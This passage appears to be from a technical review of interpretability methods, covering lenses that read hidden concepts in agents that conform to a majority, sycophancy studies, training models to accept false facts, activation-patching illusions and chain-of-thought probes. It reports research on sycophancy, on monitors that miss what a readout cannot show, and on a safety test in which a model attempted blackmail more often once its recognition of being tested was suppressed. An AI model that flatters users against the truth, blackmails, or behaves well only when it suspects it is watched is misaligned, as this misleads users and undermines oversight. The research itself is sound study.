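In three of the four models, the original bridge was often readable while the agent stated the majority's answer. The Llama result is statistically distinguishable from zero but too small to matter. The high figure for Qwen3.5-4B is based on only 54 agents and 18 different bridges, but even a cautious interval lies entirely above 0.67.

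The Sagrada Familia example is atypical. For three of the models, no agent gave the wrong answer the prompt pushed towards on questions about capitals, so most of the evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities. The chosen layers are also fairly late. In every model but Llama, they are in the last third of the network, for example layers 23 to 30 of 32 in Qwen3.5-4B.

Giving in did weaken the bridge. Ni and Zou compared the bridge's score in agents that gave in with its score on the same questions when the other agents had agreed with the right answer. The score after giving in was 89% as high in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

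### How much depends on the lens and the threshold

Part of the Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens comes from the choice of layers. For Qwen3.6-27B, the original selection rule picked only layer 62 of 64, where both lenses found the bridge equally well. Ni and Zou then wrote a new rule that selected layers where the Jacobian lens had done better on the development questions, and they used it for Llama too. For these two models, the comparison therefore tests only whether a known advantage persists when an agent gives in.

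Gemma provides a fairer comparison, because the rule for choosing its layers did not use the logit lens. Ni and Zou had predicted no difference between the lenses for Gemma. Both did about equally well on agents that kept their answer, but on agents that gave in, the Jacobian lens scored 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05.

The cut-off at 100 tokens matters as well. These are the Jacobian lens's scores with other cut-offs:

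| Model | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A study that checked only the ten highest-ranked tokens would have missed the bridge almost everywhere, while one that checked the top 500 would have reported that it persists in all four models. Ni and Zou chose a cut-off of 100 after a cut-off of 10 selected no layers on the first model's development questions, and they used 100 for every later model.

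They also compared the ranks directly, without a cut-off. In agents that gave in, the Jacobian lens ranked the original bridge above the control in all four models, typically by a factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B and 3 to 7 in the others. But on this measure the logit lens did as well as the Jacobian lens for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better for Gemma, so it also picks up the signal in these two models, though mostly outside its top 100.

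At the output layer, where the two lenses are identical, the original bridge still ranked in the top 100 logits more often than the control.

### Hiding the earlier answer

An agent that gives in can still see its own first answer in the transcript, so the word "Madrid" alone could bring up Spain without the agent working on the question again. Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with the first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)".

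| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Jacobian lens, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.25 |

The bridge was now readable in all four models, including Llama. It was also readable when the agent gave its first answer only after the others had spoken (0.21 to 0.50). The model can therefore compute Spain from the question and still write "Rome".

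However, the visible answer also had a large effect. It kept most Qwen3.5-4B agents from giving in. On questions where they gave in whether the answer was visible or hidden, hiding it lowered the score by 0.44, so the 0.85 in the main test depended partly on "Madrid" being visible. In Llama, hiding the answer raised the score by 0.23, and Ni and Zou have no firm explanation for the difference.

A control suggests that the prompt's words alone do not produce a high score for the bridge, at least in three of the models tested, even though "Sagrada Familia" might bring up Spain whatever the agent is doing. When a coordinator required all agents to state a given wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.04 or less in these three models and to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B, although the question and the earlier answer were still in the prompt. When the same models answered alone,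 the score was between 0.48 and 0.79.

### Putting the bridge back

To find out whether the model could still use the bridge, Ni and Zou strengthened it in agents that had given in. At one of the chosen layers, they added the bridge's direction $d$ from the Jacobian lens to the hidden state, scaled by the length of that state:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\, d$$

If the model still carries out the second step, adding the original bridge (Spain) should make the original answer (Madrid) more likely. With $\alpha = 0.2$, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. In Gemma, the original bridge had this effect no more often than the unrelated one (at most 4%), and in Llama it never did.

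Adding the direction of the answer, "Madrid", restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases across the four models, so the method itself did not cause the failures in Gemma and Llama. Those failures still don't prove that the bridge plays no role, because the two models may use it at another position or along another direction.

The Qwen results are exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the value of $\alpha$ after seeing them. For Qwen3.6-27B, the uncertainty intervals of the original and unrelated bridges touch. The experiment also adds more of the bridge than the agent had. It suggests the step from Spain to Madrid still works in the Qwen models, but not that the amount of Spain already present affected the answer.

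### When the reading is low

In a simpler first design, Ni and Zou tried to read the agent's preferred answer letter at the point where it states a letter. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. If the method worked, the agent's own letter should still have been detectable, but it ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

This failure makes the method's other result uninterpretable. Among agents that gave in to the majority, the original letter ranked first only about 6% of the time. Without the check, this low rate would have looked like good evidence that the majority had persuaded the agents.

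Low bridge scores are ambiguous for the same reason. An agent that has been told what to say need not work out the question, so its bridge can disappear without the agent changing its mind. For example, Llama's bridge score was 0.03 in the main test, 0.25 with the earlier answer hidden, and 0.20 when copies of the model debated freely. The last figure comes from only 29 agents.

One might hope to improve group decisions by counting what the agents represent instead of what they say. Ni and Zou tried this in the free debates. Each agent's latent vote was the candidate answer that the Jacobian lens ranked highest over the chosen layers. After the first exchange, the most common answer was correct this often:

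| Model | Stated votes | Latent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 69% |

Stated votes stayed at least as accurate in later rounds, except in Qwen3.6-27B, where their accuracy fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while the latent votes remained at 66% to 69%. Of the 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no other agent had given and only 2 adopted another agent's answer, so the drop was not due to conformity. Nobody has explained it, so it is a weak basis for preferring latent votes.

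### When the user is wrong

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always with a wrong letter. Seven models chose the user's letter 63.7% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, because a model that guesses would pick the user's letter a quarter of the time. Claims of expertise, such as being a professor, changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points.

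They then followed the answer letters through Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, the correct letter took the lead from about layer 16. When the prompt included it, the user's letter took the lead instead and became dominant around layer 19, and the correct letter never built up a strong lead before then. These curves look more like a correct answer that never formed than like the overridden truth in the paper's title. If so, reading an earlier layer would not recover the correct answer, unlike in the experiment with swapped labels.

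The measure limits how much the curves can establish. At each layer, it rescales the four logits so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Suppose the logits are 2.1 for B and 2.0 for each of the other three letters. B scores 1 and the others 0, although B's probability among the four is only 27%, so a small preference can look as decisive as a large one. More importantly, the measure covers only letters. A model could represent that Madrid is the capital of Spain without connecting it to the letter B, and Ni and Zou's failed check shows how badly a readout of letters can miss an answer.

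According to Ni and Zou, another study of answer letters, by Joswin and colleagues, also found that when an authority figure endorsed a wrong answer, the correct one was overridden or erased in late layers. Pandey, by contrast, found that when a model sycophantically agrees with a wrong claim, some attention heads still signal that the claim is wrong.

A single account of sycophancy may not fit every model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion. Their representations are more unified in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B. A detector built from factual errors could therefore miss flattery about opinions in one model and catch it in another.

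### A falsehood with no sign of disbelief

If a model can answer as though a falsehood were true while its hidden states mark it as false, the absence of such a mark might indicate that the model accepts the falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for this mark in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. They put false statements, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, in a special tag in the prompt. At each layer between 16 and 28 of Qwen3-8B, they counted how many of the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

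At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false statements and 0.007 for true ones, so it clearly distinguished between them. When it went along with a false statement, it almost always attributed the information to the prompt.

The researchers then trained the model to treat whatever the tag contained as true, using documents about thousands of invented facts, each preceded by its fact in the tag. Afterwards, new false statements in the tag produced 0.013 words of disbelief, about as many as true ones (0.010). Fitting a new lens to the trained model made no difference, so the result was not simply due to the old lens failing.

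Training also reduced the signal outside the tag, but did not remove it. For another set of false statements, placed in the prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, the count was at most 0.01.

Sutradhar and Roger define belief as behaving as if the statement were true, and by that standard the result was mixed. After two challenges from the user, the trained model still upheld the false statement in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. It did not uphold the statement in the other 53%, even though its hidden states had shown almost no disbelief. The lens score also did not predict which statements the model would uphold (rank correlation of 0.03). In a version trained further against mentioning the tag, lower scores were associated with upholding the statement more often.

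Finding no sign of disbelief is therefore only weak evidence that the model believes the tagged fact. Training on documents that treat the fact as true may teach a model not to bring up words such as "false" after the tag, whatever else it represents.

### Representing a premise and believing it

A model represents that the Sagrada Familia stands in Spain if it has a state that carries this content. The state may carry the same content when the model asserts the claim, considers it, quotes it or is about to deny it. Philosophers call such stances towards a claim *propositional attitudes*, and belief is one of them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses Feng and colleagues' probes as a way to decode whole claims instead of isolated concepts. These probes help to identify the content, but an output such as "Greg lives in Italy" doesn't show which attitude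 the model has towards that claim.

Ni and Zou's data show why representing a premise can't be equated with believing it. Agents that gave in represented the bridge behind the majority's answer as well as their own, with scores of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. If every represented premise were a belief, these agents would on average hold two incompatible beliefs about the same question, though Ni and Zou did not test whether single agents represented both bridges at once. For most of their questions, the majority's answer fits many possible bridges, so the majority's bridge may be represented only because it is associated with that answer.

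A belief should also affect how the model handles other tasks. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with tasks that depend on a false fact without asking about it, such as planning a trip to the Canadian capital with its altitude in mind. To test for silent dissent in a similar way, one could ask an agent that has just answered "Rome" which language the guides at the Sagrada Familia speak. An answer that fits Spain would be better evidence of a retained belief than a high rank for "Spain", particularly if the agent gave it while the majority was still pressing for Italy.

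*Still no lie detector for LLMs* rejects general arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and treats whether they do as a largely empirical question. It argues that tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals, which gives some reason to expect belief-like states. On that view, an agent that computes Spain and writes "Rome" might have kept its belief or only a useful intermediate result. The lens gives the same reading either way.

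## Testing whether the model uses what a reader finds

Reading "Spain" in the hidden states of a model that writes "Rome" doesn't show whether Spain affected the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens. Fully showing that a model uses some content requires answering four questions, each more demanding than the last. The table applies them to "spider" in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

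| Question | A positive result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the content decodable? | A lens or probe finds "spider" in a middle layer | The reader supplies the word itself |
| Is the readout specific to it? | "Spider" ranks far above other animals, and only in prompts about spiders | "Spider" accompanies "webs" but has no effect on the answer |
| Does changing it change the answer as predicted? | Replacing "spider" with "ant" turns 8 into 6 | The edit brings the new answer with it, or opens a route the model doesn't normally use |
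| Does removing it stop the computation? | Without "spider", the model no longer answers 8 | The edit damages the model in general |

A probe's accuracy shows only that content can be decoded. Controls such as Hewitt and Liang's random categories, or Ni and Zou's unrelated bridges, test whether the readout is specific. Replacing content and removing it are both interventions, but they can give different results. For example, if the model has a second route to the answer, replacing "spider" may change the answer, while removing "spider" leaves it at 8.

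### Patching, ablation and swaps

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves an activation from a run on the first prompt and inserts it at the same place in a run on the second. If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation matters for recalling a landmark's location.

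The result of a patching test depends on which layer is patched. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), a model answers "Moscow" to a prompt about Russia. Replacing the hidden state at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt changed the answer to "Tokyo" at every layer up to 21. From layer 22 onward, the answer stayed "Moscow" because the model had already moved the relevant information from "Russia" to later tokens. Someone who patched only layer 25 could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the country's name.

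A hidden state holds many things besides the country, and copying all of it moves them all. To test one concept, researchers edit the hidden state along a single direction $v$ of length 1. Patching from run A into run B then replaces only the amount of $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

*Ablation* removes that amount instead:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

For the spider experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used a *coordinate swap*, which exchanges two concepts within one run. They took the Jacobian lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix $V$, and worked out how much of each the hidden state contains:

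$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Everything in the hidden state outside these two directions stays the same.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions for two animals probably overlap. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (3.6, 0.8, 5). This state is 3 parts "spider" and 1 part "ant", plus a 5 in the third coordinate that belongs to neither. Projecting it onto each direction separately would give 3.6 for "spider" and 2.8 for "ant", which overstates both because of the overlap. The pseudoinverse recovers the correct amounts, 3 and 1. Swapping them and leaving the 5 unchanged gives (2.8, 2.4, 5).

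### Redirecting a two-step answer

Gurnee and colleagues assembled 50 two-step questions with known bridges to test how often such swaps work. For each question, they replaced the bridge with a random one of the same type at every token position, and counted a success if the model's top answer became the one that fits the new bridge. The swaps succeeded in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

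Some swaps also changed words other than the swapped-in concept and the final answer. Sonnet 4.5 continued the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already readable at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and then "light".

A successful swap may be misleading if the direction for the bridge contains part of the answer. The "spider" direction might include a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6", since the words often occur together. The swap would then insert part of the answer, and the model would not have to look up how many legs an ant has. To test for this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each edit worked. If the bridge swap worked by inserting the answer, it should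 take effect at the same depth as the direct swap. It took effect a median of about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the bridge before it has computed the answer.

Nanda, in his review of the paper, considers a related alternative. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, then add the two together to get "Paris" without ever looking up the capital of France. Both "France" and "Paris" could then contain a general direction for "Frenchness", and replacing either should work about equally well. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude. In his group's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge. He suspects the facts were too easy and included pairs, such as France and Paris, that are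 related in this simple way. The result from Claude therefore may not hold for another model, even on the same kind of question.

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test, because the same number can be used at different steps of a calculation. To solve "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for 42 with the direction for 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 70 (63 + 7). When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same direction led to two different answers, so it could not simply have contained the answer. Replacing the 17 or the 4 had almost no effect, and the researchers conclude that the model does the first addition outside the directions that the lens can read.

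They confirmed the order of the steps in Opus 4.5 without using the lens to edit. They averaged hidden states over many prompts in which an intermediate result had some other value, subtracted the average for the true value, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Changing 21 flipped the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, changing 42 only at around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. The lens first shows each number clearly at these same depths, so the agreement doesn't depend on the lens's directions.

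### A small part with most of the effect

Swaps along the lens's directions don't show whether other parts of the hidden state would work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a separate, probe-like representation of each bridge. They averaged hidden states over prompts with different clues to the same bridge and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all bridges. They split the resulting direction into the part that up to 25 of the lens's directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance.

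| What they swapped, on 90 two-step questions | Answer followed the new bridge |
|---|---|
| The lens's own direction for the bridge | 60% |
| The part of the probe direction inside the lens's space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with re-entry blocked | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder works by itself. Later layers might detect the new bridge in the remainder and write it back along the lens's directions. To prevent this, the researchers held the bridge's coordinates in the lens's space at their values from the unedited run. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, so the remainder had mainly worked through those directions.

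However, holding the coordinates fixed also keeps supplying the original bridge, which works against the edit, so the 6% figure may understate what the remainder can do alone. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between 61% and 28%, because neither of those edits had it.

A similar split appeared in a simpler task, in which the model thinks of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Swapping the part inside the lens's space brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

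Most of the differences in the hidden state between one bridge and another had little direct effect on the answer. A probe trained to recognise the bridge can use any of these differences, so it can be accurate even if it relies mostly on those that the answer hardly depends on.

### Readable but idle, used but unreadable

The same word can be readable in several tasks even though the model uses it in only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and combined each passage with different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readout about equally often in every task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

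| Task for a Spanish passage | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

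Across eight passages, the model's reports and inferences followed the swap almost every time, while its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The swap didn't alter the passage, so the model could still have taken the language from the text when continuing it. But it could also have done this when asked for an author, and its answers to that question followed the swap.

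The word "Spanish" in a readout is thus evidence about how the model answers the author question, but almost no evidence about how it continues the text. An intervention showing that a model uses a concept in one task doesn't establish that it uses the concept in another. In Ni and Zou's agents, for example, a bridge that produces the answer when a model works alone may play no part once the model has adopted the majority's answer.

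A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. In the passage with fixed-width lines, Sonnet 4.5 kept track of line length without any numbers in the readout. When the researchers replaced every line length in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. The same edit changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length of a line, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number. The model had the information in all three tasks, but only in the two question tasks was it in a form that the lens could read and edit. A monitor that checks only the readout would miss what the model does with information in the other form.

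Even within one task, the role of a concept can change with depth. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the model was asked to name that country in one version of the task and a different country in the other. Removing "France" in the last part of the middle band of layers made the model less likely to say it in both versions. Removing it in the first part of that band barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The early representation apparently helped the model avoid the word, so it would have been a mistake to read "France" there as a sign that the model was about to say it.

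To test two-step questions as a group, the researchers removed the lens's ten most active directions at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, but performance on MMLU multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text hardly changed. The edit had therefore not broken the model in general, which is the usual worry with ablation.

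### Failed edits

An edit can fail for reasons other than the model not using the content. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap works in many contexts, for example whether replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The target answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words worked in none.

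Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was already weak in the readout. The model may compute with small numbers outside the lens's directions, or represent them along directions different from those of the number words. The researchers can't tell which. Swaps of 21 and 42 succeeded in the arithmetic problem, so the complete failure with number words doesn't extend to all numbers.

Timing can also make a swap fail. *MicroLens* describes a prompt that asks for the opposite of "undue". Replacing "undue" with "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens still showed formatting tokens at both words' positions, so there was nothing meaningful to swap. By layer 21, the model had already passed the word's information to later tokens. For the pair "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap failed at every layer, because "comfortable" didn't enter the lens's top five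 tokens until layer 23, after the model had passed its information on. The model could use such a word without any swap showing it.

Ablating a component can leave the answer unchanged even though that component had been producing it. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that some components that are inactive in normal runs take over when researchers ablate another. Removal can also fail because the ablated direction is imprecise. Nanda points out that ablating a direction from the Jacobian lens removes only a fraction of the concept. Pushing harder in the opposite direction can make up for this, but it also amplifies any error in the direction.

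### Edits that work for the wrong reason

A successful edit can be misleading even if the answer changes exactly as predicted. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output. In between, it has a hidden state of three numbers:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first number always equals $x$, so a probe could read $x$ from it perfectly, but the number has no effect on the output. The second number could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

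Suppose a researcher patches along the direction that combines the first two, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with $x = 3$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The edit has exactly the predicted effect without changing the third number, which is the one the network uses. The idle number differs between the runs, and patching along $v$ adds part of that difference to the dormant number. The network would never reach this state in normal operation, because the second number is never 1.

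Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Removing the same direction from (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as it would if the researcher had removed the third number instead. The misleading direction therefore passes all four tests. Patching its two components separately reveals the problem, because neither has any effect alone.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats John's name as the person who gives something away. The model has to complete the sentence with the recipient, "Mary". It does this partly by passing on whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers copied layer 8 activations between sentences with the names in opposite order, which should make the model answer "John". They used optimisation to find the single direction with the largest such effect,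 once inside the feed-forward layer and once in the residual stream.

| What they patched | Reduction in Mary's lead over John | Answers that became "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

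Mary's lead is the difference between the two names' logits, so a reduction of 100% makes them equally likely. Patching the whole feed-forward activation had no useful effect, but patching a single direction inside it removed almost half of the lead. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output. In the same check, the direction in the residual stream still reduced the lead by 127.5%. The researchers argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

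It is debatable how much of this is an illusion. In the tiny network, what counts as dormant depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the axes puts the misleading direction in the place of the genuine one. One could also describe the feed-forward layer as containing two directions that both carry the position of the names and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because their results suggest that almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

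The Jacobian lens avoids part of the problem. A Jacobian measures effects on the output, so in the tiny network its direction is (0, 2, 1), which leaves out the idle first number but still includes the dormant second one. Patching along this direction from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$ gives (1, 0.8, 1.4) and raises the output by 2 points to 3, with 1.6 of those points coming through the dormant number. A successful patch along a lens direction therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses every part of that direction to compute its answer. This makes the agreement with averaged hidden states in the arithmetic problem valuable, since those averages come from states that the model reaches without any editing.

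Longer outputs make these tests harder to interpret, because what a model writes affects what it does next. One of the safety tests in which Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail someone. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This could mean that the model had silently recognised the test and behaved well partly for that reason. Nanda suggests that the edit affected the model's behaviour mainly by stopping it from writing such words. He still expects silent recognition to have had some effect, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

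### Applying the same tests to logits

Logits pass the intervention tests automatically. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so raising the logit for "Rome" above the one for "Madrid" always changes the answer. Logits are closer than any hidden state to the model's choice of one token over another. But the edit succeeds because of how decoding selects tokens, so its success gives no evidence about how the model arrived at "Madrid".

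The logits also have no effect on later text beyond the choice of token. In a standard model, attention gives later positions access to the hidden states of earlier positions, but not to their logits. If the model picks "Madrid", the rest of the text will be the same whether that token's probability was 0.6 or 0.9, if nothing else differs. A hidden state in a middle layer can affect later words directly, as the planned rhyme did.

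The more basic limit is that different computations can produce the same logits. The tiny network outputs 3 from both its normal state (3, 0, 3) and the patched state (2, 1, 1). One language model might go from the Sagrada Familia to Spain to Madrid, while another has memorised that the basilica and Madrid go together. Both could give Madrid a logit of 5, Barcelona 3 and Rome 1. If all their other logits matched too, reading more of them would not help, because the full logit vector determines the final hidden state except for its length. Any difference would lie in earlier layers. In this respect, a middle layer is useful because of where it sits in the computation, regardless of how much information it holds.

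Two computations can also arrive at the same hidden state in layer 20, so a single hidden state has a milder form of the same weakness. To tell the computations apart, a researcher has to look at earlier layers or intervene. An intervention that replaces Spain with Italy should change the answer from "Madrid" to "Rome" in the model that uses the bridge, but have no effect in the one that memorised the answer.

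Experiments of this kind still depend on the logits to measure the result, because the written answer is often too coarse. In GPT-2 Small, editing the best direction in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of the answers but removed nearly half of Mary's lead in the logits. Someone who looked only at the words would have concluded that the edit did almost nothing and would have had no reason to investigate it.

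## Reasoning spread over many tokens

Most of the evidence so far comes from a single token position, usually the one just before the model answers. Many models now write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so researchers have to choose which position to examine as well as which layer.

Writing also changes what a model can compute. Within the network, information only moves upwards. A hidden state at layer 20 can affect layers 21 and above, at its own position and at later ones, but never layer 5. A written token brings information back to the bottom of the network and passes through every layer again. If the model writes "The Sagrada Familia is in Spain", it can start looking up the capital of Spain in the first layers. With 40 layers and 100 written tokens, a calculation can run through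 up to about 4,000 layers in sequence instead of 40. But each token, chosen from a vocabulary of 128,256, carries at most 17 bits, and the lower layers never receive the rest of what the upper layers computed.

### Three ways to follow the answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to find out when a model has settled on its answer. It tests DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on easier questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

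One method uses only the text. A second language model reads the chain up to some point and either names the answer the chain has settled on or replies "N/A". *Forced answering* cuts the chain at that point, adds a prompt that asks for the answer, and compares the logits of the letters A to D. The third method is a probe that the researchers trained to predict the model's eventual answer from the hidden states before the cut. The relevant information may sit at any of thousands of positions $t$, so the probe also learns how much weight $a_t$ to give each one. In its basic form:

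$$a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(W\sum_t a_t h_t\Bigr)$$

Training sets the vector $q$ and the matrix $W$.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the eventual answer well from the start of the chain, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast as the difference in slope between the accuracy curve for the probe or forced answers and the curve for the text monitor. A value near zero means both improved at about the same rate.

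| Model and questions | Probe against text | Forced answer against text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call the chains on easy questions *performative*, because the model keeps writing apparent deliberation after its answer has become predictable. The measure alone can't establish that. A curve that starts near its maximum can rise very little, so the value will be high whenever a model can answer at once, regardless of what it writes next. The text monitor also had to wait until the chain indicated an answer, even if a knowledgeable reader could have guessed it earlier. A model that had a likely answer and was actually checking it would produce the same curves.

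Stopping the model once the probe was confident gave better evidence that much of the text was unnecessary. It reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Some of the text did reflect real changes, since backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in chains where the probe's confidence also shifted considerably. However, these shifts did not consistently happen at the same point as the backtracking or realisations.

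*Reasoning Theater* also helps explain a result that seems to contradict it. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* trains linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to identify the correct answer, using 500 two-option questions. The chains averaged 260 tokens, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens. The post concludes that the model uses the chain as a scratchpad and computes its answer at the end. However, these probes read one position at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes fail even in cases where a probe that combines positions succeeds. The answer may have been present earlier but spread over many tokens.

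### What interruption changes

A forced answer shows what the model would answer if someone stopped it, but the model may not have worked out that answer before it was stopped. The added prompt is several tokens long, and the model runs through all its layers for each of them before it answers, so it may work out the answer only then. In the extreme case, the chain is cut before its first word, and the model answers the question without a chain. A right answer there shows that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the answer would have been in its hidden states as it wrote the first sentence of the chain.

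Interruption can also make the answer worse. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) stopped Llama 3.1 8B partway through mathematics problems and told it to give the answer in two or three words if it already knew it. They checked 100 problems from each of three datasets by hand. With 99% of the chain of thought complete, the forced answer matched the uninterrupted one in 88% of school problems and 81% of algebra problems, but only 57% of Olympiad problems. The missing 1% may sometimes have contained the last step, but it probably can't explain all of the mismatch. A change in the forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the model was undecided.

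A probe does not change the chain of thought, but like any trained decoder, it may compute something that the model did not. Agreement between a probe and forced answers is more convincing than either alone, because the two methods fail for different reasons.

### Predicting success before the answer

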